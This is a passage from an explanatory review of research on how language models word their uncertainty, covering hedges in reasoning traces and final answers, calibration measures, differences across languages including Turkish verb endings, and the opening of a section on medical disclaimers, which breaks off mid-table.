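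Some specific hedges mislead in another way, by presenting the model's ignorance as a gap in human knowledge. When the original Mistral named the wrong parents for Aegon the Conqueror, a king in George R. R. Martin's novels, the trained version wrote that their identity "remains uncertain". A reader could take this to mean the books leave the question open. The instructions for preparing the training data encouraged this confusion by listing "There is no information about" as an acceptable hedge alongside "I am not sure". A fact-checker that treats every expression of doubt as a hedge won't distinguish between saying that the answer is unknown and saying that the model doesn't know it.

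Broad hedges can also inflate precision. Yang and colleagues tried to exclude them from the score by using GPT-4o to identify them, but many remain in their breakdown of justified hedges for the prompted models. When a model has little information about Annabel, its statement that it lacks details of her early life is almost certain to be correct. Part of the untrained Mistral's 76.6 percent precision may therefore come from caveats only slightly more useful than "some details may be inaccurate".

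## Doubt in reasoning traces and confidence in final answers

In a reasoning trace, a model breaks the problem into steps, tries out answers and checks them before it gives its final answer. Much of this text sounds hesitant. "Maybe it's in the cockpit" is an ordinary hedge. "Wait" interrupts a line of reasoning, and "let me check" introduces a test of it. Neither weakens a particular claim, but both suggest that the model has not yet settled on an answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that traces often contain "I think" and "maybe", while the output of other models rarely does.

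Users may never see these doubts. Anyone who runs an open model such as Qwen3 or gpt-oss can read the whole trace. When *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the developers supplied only condensed summaries of the traces. A product can also hide the trace completely, leaving the user with only the wording of the final answer.

### Scoring a trace step by step

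Gani and colleagues tested whether the wording of a model's reasoning traces reflects its intrinsic confidence. They gave seven open models up to 1,000 questions from each of five datasets: AIME (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), SuperGPQA (graduate-level science), LegalBench (legal reasoning) and MuSR (short stories that require inference). They split each trace into steps at the blank lines, had an LLM judge score how decisive each step was, and compared these scores with three estimates of the model's confidence.

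| Estimate | How it works | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| RCC | Uses hidden states to link each step to the one before, and combines token probabilities along the chain | The model gave high probability to the words in this step and earlier ones |
| DeepConf | Compares the probabilities of the five likeliest next tokens | Few other words were plausible |
| Sampling consistency | Keeps the trace up to a given step and generates ten new continuations | The model would probably take the same step again |

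The next table gives the results for two of the models on an easier and a harder dataset, without any request to hedge.

| Model and dataset | Answers right | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 62.8% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, Humanity's Last Exam | 6.3% | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
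| QwQ-32B, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.2% | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B was right a tenth as often on Humanity's Last Exam as on AIME, but its decisiveness was less than a fifth lower. That looks like extreme overconfidence, but the decisiveness of a step is not confidence in the final answer. A long solution can fail because of one bad step. If a trace had 20 steps, each with an independent 87 percent chance of being right, all 20 would be right only 6 percent of the time:

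0.87²⁰ ≈ 0.06

A fairly assertive trace can therefore be reasonable even when the final answer is probably wrong. Some failures may also be unfinished attempts, since many of DeepSeek-R1-8B's traces on both datasets ran close to the length limit.

Gani and colleagues scored the traces, not the final answers. The 0.68 applies to text that many users would not see, and the final answers could have sounded either more or less confident than the traces.

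Their faithfulness score is a version of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model actually uses. These two models scored between 0.65 and 0.79. As with cMFG, a model can score well even if its wording never changes, and a narrow range makes this easier. For example, if a model's confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.0 and every step has a decisiveness of 0.8, the score is 0.9. These scores therefore can't be compared with the cMFG scores of ordinary assistants.

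### Disagreement between the estimates

Whether a trace sounds too sure or too hesitant depends on which estimate of confidence the researchers use.

| Estimate | Wording surer than the model | Wording less sure than the model |
|---|---|---|
| RCC | 27% | 65% |
| DeepConf | 31% | 54% |
| Sampling consistency | 45% | 46% |

By two of the three estimates, the usual fault was too much hesitation, although the accuracy figures give the opposite impression. The estimates also differ in how closely they correlate with the wording. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf but only 0.10 with sampling consistency.

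Part of the disagreement comes from the scales. DeepConf averages the negative logarithms of the five highest token probabilities, divides by 8 and caps the result at 1. If a model gives one token a probability of 96 percent and four others 1 percent each, its confidence is

−(ln 0.96 + 4 × ln 0.01) / (5 × 8) ≈ 0.46

A model that is almost certain of its next word gets a score below one half. Gani and colleagues chose 8 as the divisor to fit the values they saw in early tests. A different divisor would change the share of traces that count as too hesitant.

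Another weakness of sampling consistency is that a simple mistake can be easier to repeat than a complicated correct argument. In one MuSR story, the model must work out where a character would look for a logbook that somebody has moved without his knowledge. QwQ-32B gave the wrong answer after a three-step trace, with a sampling confidence of 1.00. DeepSeek-R1-8B answered correctly after 147 steps, with a sampling confidence of 0.54.

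### The effect of reasoning training

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary assistants with versions that other researchers had trained further on reasoning traces. In the table, each arrow points from the ordinary version to the reasoning version.

| Model and dataset | Decisiveness | RCC confidence | DeepConf confidence | Faithfulness, using RCC |
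|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.82 → 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SuperGPQA | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.82 → 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 0.97 → 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.96 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SuperGPQA | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.88 → 0.64 |

The reasoning versions produced text with much more hesitation and self-correction, but their estimated confidence changed far less. Gani and colleagues conclude that the training made the models sound more cautious without making that caution faithful to their confidence.

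The drop in decisiveness is real, but three features of the comparison make it harder to interpret. Both reasoning versions learned by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1, so they may have copied its hesitations along with its methods. A model that developed its habits through reinforcement learning might use "wait" more selectively. The ordinary assistants also have no separate trace, so the comparison is between everything they wrote, including the worked solution, and the reasoning versions' rough notes. Finally, the judge's prompt gives a score of 0.011 to an example consisting of two questions, so "Wait, is that right?" would probably get a similar score even if it only introduces a routine check.

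Another pair of models showed the opposite effect. Qwen3-8B, already a reasoning model, scored 0.55 for faithfulness on Humanity's Last Exam using DeepConf. DeepSeek-R1-8B, built on the same base model but trained on traces from a larger DeepSeek model, scored 0.79. Its wording was more decisive than Qwen3-8B's and its token-level confidence was lower, so its decisiveness and confidence matched more closely. Training a model to imitate traces can therefore raise or lower its decisiveness, depending on the comparison model.

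Gani and colleagues prompted models to express uncertainty in the trace, with and without a *MetaFaith* prompt about self-awareness, but average faithfulness barely changed under any of the three estimates. With the combined prompt, DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy on AIME rose from 63 to 77 percent, but its decisiveness rose only from 0.83 to 0.85. The *MetaFaith* prompt includes an instruction to include expressions of confidence "in every answer you give", so it may have changed the final answers, which the researchers did not score.

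### Hedges and checks as signs of error

Hedges in a trace can help predict errors even if they don't match the model's confidence at each step. *SELFDOUBT* combines them with phrases that show the model checking its work, such as "verify" and "substitute back". Its hedge-to-verify ratio is

HVR = h / (v + 1)

where h is the number of hedges in the trace and v the number of checking phrases. A trace with six hedges and two checks has a ratio of 2, and one with six hedges and five checks has a ratio of 1. The idea is that a check may resolve the doubt that a hedge expresses.

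Pandey and colleagues built a separate word list for each model. They used several language models to generate a starting vocabulary, then used a program to search 90 of that model's traces for phrases with similar meanings. They tested seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows the results when a trace or summary contained no hedge.

| Model | Text available | Share with no hedge | Right when there was no hedge |
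|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Full trace | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | Full trace | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Full trace | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Full trace | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Summary | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 0.9% | 57.1% |
| All | Both | 25.4% | 96.1% |

A summary without hedges usually indicated a correct answer for every model except Gemini, which produced only seven such summaries. Pandey and colleagues reviewed the 54 apparent errors by hand and attributed only eight to the models, which would raise the accuracy to 99.4 percent. But that figure counts the answers to 16 ambiguous questions as correct.

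The presence of a hedge is much less informative. The paper's other figures imply that the models were right about 80 percent of the time overall and, if so, they were still right about 75 percent of the time when the trace contained a hedge. Part of the pattern is probably due to easy questions, which models can solve at once without writing "maybe".

The ratio also uses the number of hedges and checks, so it can separate hesitant traces from one another. Its average AUROC was 0.75, about the same as for the confidence percentages the models gave when asked. Adding the two together raised it to 0.79. Trace length combined with stated confidence reached 0.78, and the difference was not statistically significant. The hedge-to-verify ratio is therefore useful, but not clearly better than a token count.

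What a model writes after hedging may matter more than the hedge. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) labels behaviours in the visible responses of seven leading models to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions. Responses that acknowledged uncertainty were less accurate. Responses whose confidence rose and fell with the strength of the reasoning were right 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the others. This near-perfect result suggests that the labels partly depended on whether the reasoning was correct, so it is weak evidence that wording alone can identify right answers.

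### Stated confidence after reasoning

A model may be able to use a trace that explores several answers to judge how sure it should be. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 270 questions. They controlled the length of the trace by cutting it off or, when the model tried to stop early, adding the word "Wait". The model then gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage.

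Without a reasoning trace, the confidence percentages hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80. Average confidence stayed near 95 percent for right answers but fell to about 80 percent for wrong ones. Accuracy also rose, from 41 to 63 percent, but this can't explain the whole gain in AUROC. On questions that only required a fact, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but raised accuracy by just two points.

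Podolak and Verma also had GPT-4o-mini predict the final answers from the traces, and used the uncertainty of these predictions as a second confidence score. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own percentages. They conclude that the uncertainty must appear in the text before the model can report it.

The similar AUROCs make the trace a plausible source of the percentages, but not necessarily the only one. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.57, so they often differed in which answers they marked as doubtful. GPT-4o-mini may also have used its own knowledge of the subject to recognise a weak argument.

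Yoon and colleagues found a similar benefit in a larger comparison. They tested six reasoning models against ordinary models built on the same base, using six sets of questions. Each model had to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

One pair shows that the gain doesn't depend on higher accuracy. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57 percent right and its ordinary counterpart got 64 percent. GLM-Z1 still had a lower expected calibration error (0.21 against 0.25) and a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64). But the 33 wins probably overstate the evidence, because the main tables list identical results for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, which looks like a copying error.

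Yoon and colleagues also interrupted traces at different points and asked for an answer. In one example, the answer was "Cleisthenes" throughout, but the model's confidence fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as their traces progressed, and worsened when the researchers removed behaviours such as exploring alternatives.

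This seems to contradict the 2026 finding that reasoning training made models less faithful, but the two studies measured different things.

| | Yoon and colleagues | Gani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text scored | A confidence level given with the final answer | Each step of the trace |
| Type of marking | Elicited | Default in the matched comparison |
| Standard | Whether the answer was right | Estimated confidence at that step |
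| Reasoning versions | Better in 33 of 36 comparisons | Worse in all four comparisons |

Both results can hold for the same model. It might write "maybe" before a series of steps it assigns high probability, which would lower its faithfulness score. If those steps rule out two other answers, the confidence it states at the end may still be sensible. Neither study shows whether the model would hedge in an ordinary final answer, when it isn't asked for its confidence.

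### Doubt that the final answer leaves out

In an example from Gani and colleagues, QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence from a court opinion overruled an earlier decision. Its reasoning trace includes the statement "I'm uncertain because the absence of prior case details makes it speculative". The final answer omits this doubt, gives a legal explanation and ends with "Thus, the answer is 'No'". That was correct, but a user who read only the final answer would not learn that the model had lacked information about the earlier case.

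In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) measured this kind of loss in models that answer questions about videos. They simulated simple physical events, such as balls falling through pegs, and made two versions of each video. One showed enough to determine the outcome. In the other, a wall hid the outcome or the video stopped too early, so the model should have declined to answer. They then examined about 100 unjustified answers per model and checked the reasoning models' traces for doubts that the final output left out.

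Qwen3-VL Think had the highest rate, with 24 percent of its unjustified answers following traces that expressed doubt. Leaving that doubt out of the final answer could therefore account for about a quarter of its unjustified answers, but not for the rest, whose traces expressed none. The sample also excludes cases in which the model declined to answer, so we can't use it to estimate how often a doubtful trace leads to a confident answer.

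With reasoning, one model abstained less often and another abstained more often. Averaged over the whole test, Qwen3-VL abstained on 38 percent of the unanswerable questions in its ordinary version and 29 percent in its reasoning version. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 34 percent without reasoning and 49 percent with it.

Pramono and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of a smaller Qwen model. The classifier distinguished answerable from unanswerable videos with an AUROC of up to 0.91, but the model itself abstained on only 28 percent of the unanswerable questions. This counts against Podolak and Verma's view that uncertainty becomes available only through the trace, at least for doubts about missing visual evidence. It also suggests that some models need more help expressing a doubt than detecting it.

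None of these studies counts the hedges in both a model's trace and its final answer to the same question. The closest comparison is between two studies that used different models and questions. The approximate overall accuracy in *SELFDOUBT* implies that about 95 percent of wrong answers followed a trace or summary with at least one hedge. In the test by Sadi and colleagues, only 25 percent of wrong answers contained a hedge. Much of this large gap must come from length, since a trace can run to several thousand words.

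Summaries of reasoning traces can leave out doubt expressed in the full traces. Across the models in *SELFDOUBT*, 35 percent of summaries had no hedge, compared with 18 percent of full traces. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to compression, but the summaries and full traces came from different models. Gemini's results also don't fit this explanation, because 99 percent of its summaries contained a hedge.

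A special marker could make doubt easier for software to detect. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes an "uncertain" tag in its trace when it may be wrong. In one example, the model correctly names tellurium as the element with the symbol Te and writes no tag, which the paper treats as the desired behaviour. But the model also writes in the trace that tellurium came from copper ore in the Ural Mountains, when its discoverer found it in gold ore from Transylvania. If the tag applies to the whole trace, readers get no warning of a false detail beside a correct answer.

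### How a trace can commit the model to an answer

Under one proposed mechanism, a model becomes confident after a doubtful trace partly because its final answer repeats a conclusion it has already written. Suppose a model measuring an object in a picture hesitates, then writes "so it must be 3 inches". The final answer "3 inches" is now highly probable, even if the true length is 2 inches.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this implicit answer conditioning. They studied vision-language models, which process both images and text. For each answer, the change in confidence caused by the trace is

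Δs = s(answer | question, trace) − s(answer | question)

where s is a score based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens. According to their account, this change is positive on average and about the same size for right and wrong answers. The model becomes surer without getting better at telling which answers are right.

They tested the idea on 3,900 questions by hiding every mention of the predicted answer in the trace and recalculating the answer's probability. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 when confidence ranks answers perfectly and 0 when it ranks them at random.

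| Condition | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning, with the answer hidden | 0.475 |
| Reasoning, with as many random tokens hidden | 0.210 |

Hiding the answer restored nearly all the lost quality, while hiding random tokens restored little. This is strong evidence that repeating an answer makes its probability less informative, at least on these questions. The test was less conclusive on visual mathematics problems, because hiding random tokens itself did substantial damage.

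Welch and colleagues suggest generating several complete traces and checking whether the answers agree. Reasoning raised this method's prediction rejection ratio from 0.35 to 0.68 on the mathematics problems, but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.26 on a pet breed identification task. Gani and colleagues' sampling method instead keeps all the earlier steps, so if those steps already favour an answer, the new continuations will tend to favour it too.

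The experiment concerns probabilities rather than wording, so it doesn't show that commitment removes hedges from final answers. If commitment does remove them, an unhedged final answer could accurately reflect the model's confidence at that moment without showing how uncertain the model was when it started.

A text-only model's growing confidence can also be informative about whether its answer is correct. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tracked token-level uncertainty through the traces of five small models on arithmetic and logic problems. Uncertainty fell in both correct and incorrect traces, as the commitment account would predict, but it fell more steeply in the correct ones. The shape of this decline predicted whether an answer would be right with an AUROC of up to 0.81, and the first 300 tokens of a trace were enough to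 reach 0.80.

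## How marking differs across five languages

The studies of wording described so far mostly tested models in English. Speakers of other languages hedge in different amounts and in different ways, so a model that hedges at the English rate could sound blunt in Japanese. Models also tend to be less accurate outside English, so the same confident wording is more misleading there.

The main comparison is in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), which extends the English exam study by Zhou and colleagues to French, German, Japanese and Mandarin.

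### What linguists expect

In the research that Rathi and colleagues review, English and French speakers mostly use moderate expressions such as "I'm pretty sure" and "I believe". Japanese speakers routinely use weaker ones, such as "I think" and "maybe". German and Mandarin speakers use more boosters.

Rathi and colleagues call these patterns robust across speakers and subjects. The works they cite include a study of spoken Japanese, but several deal with specialised writing, such as book reviews, accounting standards, popular science and scientific prose. One of their two sources for German is about how people interpret expressions of uncertainty, not how often they use them. These norms are therefore only a rough guide to how a German or Japanese speaker would comment on an exam answer.

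### Parallel questions and borrowed phrases

The researchers tested GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all released in 2024. They used the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions from MMLU in every language and ran each one with three different prompts. They used a hand-checked machine translation for Japanese and Google Translate for French, German and Mandarin.

Each prompt contained ten worked examples, each with an answer followed by a comment such as "I'm sure it's A". Ten speakers of each language had suggested phrases for these comments, and the researchers used the most common, five expressing certainty and five doubt. The examples therefore prompted the models to use markers and included phrases they could copy.

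The examples also did not reserve hedges for doubtful answers, so a model that imitated them would hedge at random. In the English prompt, "I don't know if it's C" and "I have no doubt that it is C" both follow correct answers, the first about infinite sets and the second about the lungs.

### Weak markers in Japanese, strong ones in Mandarin

Proficient speakers of each language rated the strength of GPT-4o's phrases, which Rathi and colleagues grouped as weak, moderate or strong. In Japanese, 59 percent of the model's marked answers had a weak marker, compared with 4 percent in English and 9 percent in French. The share with a strong marker was 80 percent in Mandarin, 53 percent in German and 42 percent in English. The researchers conclude that the models broadly follow the norms of each language.

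These percentages exclude answers in which the model did not follow the format or gave no marker. GPT-4o gave a marker in 89 percent of its French answers and 77 percent of its Japanese ones, but much less often in the three languages below. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Language | Answers with a marker | Strong markers among these | Strong markers among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
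| English | 29% | 42% | 12% |
| German | 55% | 53% | 29% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 80% | 19% |

Among answers that contain a marker, Mandarin has by far the largest share of strong markers, at 80 percent. But GPT-4o used markers in less than a quarter of its Mandarin answers, so German has a larger share than Mandarin when all answers are counted. The researchers collected the Mandarin answers in February 2025, five months after the others, so an update to GPT-4o in between could have affected the comparison.

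The Japanese figure depends partly on how raters interpreted one common phrase. GPT-4o often ended its Japanese comments with "to omou" ("I think"), and raters classed "X da to omou" ("I think it's X") as weak. French and German raters classed the literal equivalents, "Je pense que c'est X" and "Ich denke, dass es X ist", as moderate. If Japanese speakers do hear the phrase as weaker, the ratings are right, but the model's comments may express the same thought in all three languages. In a separate test, bilingual readers relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, which suggests that they discount Japanese hedges.

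### Strongly marked answers that were wrong

Across the five languages, about 15 percent of GPT-4o's answers with a strong marker were wrong. The rate was lowest in English, at 11 percent, and highest in Mandarin, at 18 percent.

The paper describes this rate as the fraction of all responses that have a strong marker and are wrong, but its formula, p(incorrect | strong), gives the fraction of strongly marked responses that are wrong. The figures fit the formula. If 11 percent of all the marked English answers were both strong and wrong, about 27 percent of the strong ones would be wrong, because only 42 percent were strong. That would be higher than GPT-4o's overall error rate of 19 percent on the English questions, but the paper reports that GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong markers.

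Confident errors made up about 5 of every 100 marked answers in English, 8 in German and 14 in Mandarin. These figures are the share of marked answers with strong markers multiplied by the error rate among those answers. That error rate was only 1.6 times as high in Mandarin as in English, but confident errors were about three times as common because GPT-4o also used strong markers more often in Mandarin.

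Rathi and colleagues emphasise that strongly marked answers were wrong more often in each of the other four languages than in English. This could be because the model used its markers badly or because it answered fewer questions correctly overall. The next table compares the error rate for strongly marked answers with the overall error rate, which is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

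| Language | GPT-4o, all answers | GPT-4o, strong markers | Llama 70B, all answers | Llama 70B, strong markers | Llama 8B, all answers | Llama 8B, strong markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 11% | 33% | 36% | 41% | 38% |
| French | 24% | 16% | 42% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| German | 22% | 15% | 66% | 66% | 77% | 77% |
| Japanese | 23% | 15% | 54% | 53% | 69% | 70% |
| Mandarin | 24% | 18% | 44% | not given | 58% | not given |

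In every language, GPT-4o's error rate for answers with strong markers was six to eight points below its overall error rate. Most of the extra confident errors outside English therefore seem to come from lower accuracy. Mandarin is a partial exception, because its error rate for answers with strong markers was about seven points higher than in English, while its overall rate was five points higher.

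In every language, the Llama models were about as likely to be wrong when they used a strong marker as when they didn't. In German, Llama 8B was wrong 77 percent of the time in both cases. Its two error rates were also close in English, but it was right more often there.

This comparison is rough because the overall rates appear to include answers with no marker. In Mandarin, for instance, 80 percent of marked answers were strong, and 18 percent of those were wrong. If the overall error rate of 24 percent covered only marked answers, nearly half of the marked answers that weren't strong would have to be wrong. That seems inconsistent with a model that is only slightly more accurate when it uses strong markers. GPT-4o may have been more accurate on the questions where it followed the format. Comparing strong markers with other markers on the same questions would be a cleaner test.

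The German results for Llama also look suspicious. Guessing would give an error rate of 75 percent, and Llama 8B did worse. Both models did better in Japanese and Mandarin than in German, even though Meta lists German, and not the other two, as a language that Llama 3.1 supports. A fault in the translated questions or in how the researchers read the answers could explain this.

The paper's pooled error rates for strong markers are 39.2 percent for Llama 70B and 49.0 percent for Llama 8B. The rates printed for four of the languages average 49.5 and 61.8 percent. Even if the missing Mandarin rate were zero, the averages would be 39.6 and 49.4 percent, still above the pooled rates. The pooled rates must therefore give more weight to English or contain a mistake.

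### Three raters for each language

Comparing tone across languages requires raters who can judge it in each language and who use the scale in the same way. For each language, Rathi and colleagues asked 15 proficient speakers to rate 15 phrases from 1 to 7. They kept the six speakers whose ratings were closest to the researchers' own, and three of those six rated the full set. Ratings of 1 or 2 counted as weak, 3 to 5 as moderate and 6 or 7 as strong, and the majority decided the category.

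Agreement between the three raters, measured by a multi-rater version of kappa, was 0.45 in English, 0.44 in French, 0.38 in German, 0.37 in Japanese and 0.26 in Mandarin. The researchers say this shows that the ratings are comparable across languages, but raters can agree within each language and still apply different standards from one language to the next. Even the agreement within languages was modest. Raters mostly disagreed about whether a phrase was moderate or strong, and that distinction determines how often a model is counted as sounding sure. The Mandarin figure of 80 percent is therefore the least reliable of the three shares of strong markers.

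For the Llama answers, the researchers trained a separate classifier to imitate each rater and again took the majority decision. The classifiers matched the human labels 78 percent of the time on average, compared with 84 percent for a human rater. One of the Mandarin classifiers matched them only 65 percent of the time. Random labelling errors would make the groups of markers look more alike, which may partly explain why the Llama models failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. Llama 8B also produced a marker in only 1 percent of its Mandarin answers, or about 250.

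### Advice in thirteen languages

In these results, the models chose markers after reading examples. The best evidence on default marking in more languages comes from *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026). Won and Hu took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English advice forum, translated them into 12 languages and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered in the language of the question and then translated its answer into English. A program counted the tentative words in the English translations.

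The study also tested two other setups. In one, the model read the translated question but answered in English. In the other, it read the English question and answered in English as "a native speaker" of the other language. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more or less tentative the answers were than ordinary English ones.

| Language group | Answered in the language | Question in the language, answer in English | English answer as a "native speaker" |
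|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Korean, Chinese | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Arabic, Persian, Turkish | −0.26 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| German, Dutch, Swedish | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| Spanish, Italian, Portuguese | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.24 |

The models used fewer tentative words in every other language group than in English, and the drop was largest in the East Asian languages. That seems to contradict the frequent hedges in GPT-4o's Japanese exam answers, but the East Asian group also includes Chinese and Korean, and a translator can easily leave out a sentence-final "I think" that would sound repetitive in English. Since the question's language alone made little difference, the drop must come from writing the answer in another language or from translating it back into English. Translating English answers into Japanese and back would show how many tentative words translation removes.

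Translation can't explain the result for Claude Opus 4.6. Its tentativeness dropped the most, by 0.53, when it answered in the other language, but it also dropped by 0.42 when the model read a question in another language and answered directly in English. GPT-5.5's tentativeness dropped by 0.33 when it answered in the other language and by only 0.11 when it answered in English. The two larger Gemma 4 models became slightly more tentative outside English.

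A tentative word in advice may express tact rather than doubt. The prompt asked for "only the direct answer", which probably reduced expressions of both. Tact also varies by language. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), models acting as sellers softened 12 percent of their potentially offensive moves in Korean and 4 percent in English.

### Languages with less training text

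Rathi and colleagues chose languages with plenty of training text. For languages with less, such as Swahili and Tamil, the available studies measure numerical confidence. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared 25 models in English and other languages. On average, the models' accuracy was 3.5 points lower outside English, but their confidence was only 1.8 points lower. Confidence fell by less than accuracy in 301 of 325 model-language combinations, including all those for Arabic, Swahili and Thai.

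The average gap is small, but it can matter when software accepts answers based on a confidence threshold. A threshold that let through 5 percent wrong answers in English let through 10 percent in Tamil. The gap also varied by task. On reasoning questions, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points, while on safety questions in Swahili the gap reached 11.6 points.

Other studies report mostly similar results. In four sets of results from *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), expected calibration error was 6 to 19 points higher in languages with little training text than in those with a lot. *MlingConf* (2025) found that confidence estimates worked best in English on general tasks, but that estimates for questions about a particular culture worked better in that culture's language.

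At least one paper, *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), is an exception. It asked models to judge how hard texts were to read, and their average stated confidence was 0.81 for English texts and 0.77 for texts in other languages. Its comparison of English and French articles from a children's encyclopedia suggests that the models may be relatively underconfident outside English.

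If a model's wording followed its numerical confidence, it would hedge too little in Swahili or Tamil. None of these four studies tested that.

### Do models carry English habits into other languages?

Rathi and colleagues suggest that the confident style of English outputs may spread to other languages because much of the training text and many of the human ratings are in English. Their results don't show this directly. A model that translated its English habits would use similar markers in every language, but GPT-4o's markers varied widely, perhaps partly because of the example phrases in its prompts.

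Evidence from other features of style makes the idea plausible. *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* (2024) found English-influenced vocabulary and grammar in models' French and Chinese. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) had GPT-4.5 translate English emails into Japanese using three prompts, which were a plain request, one with a description of the audience, and one with explicit instructions. As the prompts became more specific, the translations moved towards Japanese norms on four of six features, including words that intensify a request, but not on downgraders, the softening words closest to hedges.

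Language models may represent uncertainty in a way that is shared across languages. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, stories that called for a certain or an uncertain response. The model did well on more than 90 percent of the certain stories in both Chinese and Italian, but on only 44 percent of the uncertain ones in Chinese and 64 percent in Italian. The paper also reports that patterns of internal activity linked to uncertainty in English worked in the other two languages. Training that weakened such shared patterns in English could make a model sound more certain in other languages too.

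*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning made models' numerical confidence too high in languages with little training text, even when the tuning data contained none of those languages and accuracy didn't improve.

A model won't necessarily hedge in a language known for hedging. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) counted unprompted expressions of uncertainty in small base models. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia and web pages used them in less than 1 percent of outputs. A model trained on Classical Chinese texts used them in 8.3 percent of its responses on familiar material but only 3.5 percent on unfamiliar material, where a reader would want them more. Those texts often contain courtesies such as "this foolish minister does not know", which the model seems to have learned as a matter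 of style.

### Evidence in Turkish verb endings

Turkish can show how the speaker knows something through the verb ending. For a past event, "-DI" usually suggests that the speaker saw it or is committed to the claim, while "-mIş" suggests that the speaker heard about it or worked it out. English would need an extra word such as "apparently" to convey what "-mIş" does, so a list of markers translated from English would miss the ending.

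Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences that began with a trustworthy source, such as an official text message about the water supply, or a weaker one, such as the lady next door. They then gave ten language models a larger set of similar sentences. The table shows how often people and three of the models chose "-DI", excluding completions with neither ending.

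| | Trustworthy source | Less trustworthy source |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 68% | 52% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned on Turkish | 99% | 92% |
| Orbita-v0.1 | 68% | 82% |

The two Gemma models used the committed form less often when the source was weak, but they still used it for about nine in ten of those claims. Orbita used it more often when the source was weak. Most of the other models showed no reliable effect or produced too few usable endings to compare.

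The people and the models completed different numbers of sentences, and even Gemma-3-27B gave a usable ending only 65 percent of the time. When explicitly prompted to use the past tense, it gave a usable ending 96 percent of the time and still chose "-DI" for 85 percent of the claims from weak sources.

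## How hedging varies between medical, legal, contested and everyday questions

A model's wording can also change with the subject of the question. The most evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have mainly counted disclaimers and advice to see a doctor. They have paid much less attention to hedges on individual claims, such as "this is probably an allergy".

### Medical disclaimers by release year

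*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tracked disclaimers across models released between 2022 and 2025. The test set contained 500 questions that patients often type into search engines, 100 in each of five categories. It also contained 1,500 images of mammograms, chest X-rays and skin conditions, each with a short question such as "What does my mammogram mean?" Every model received each item three times.

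An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it stated outright that the model was not a medical professional, with a phrase such as "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice". Advice to consult a doctor did not count, because it doesn't describe the model's limits.

| Release year | Models | Answers to medical questions with a disclaimer |
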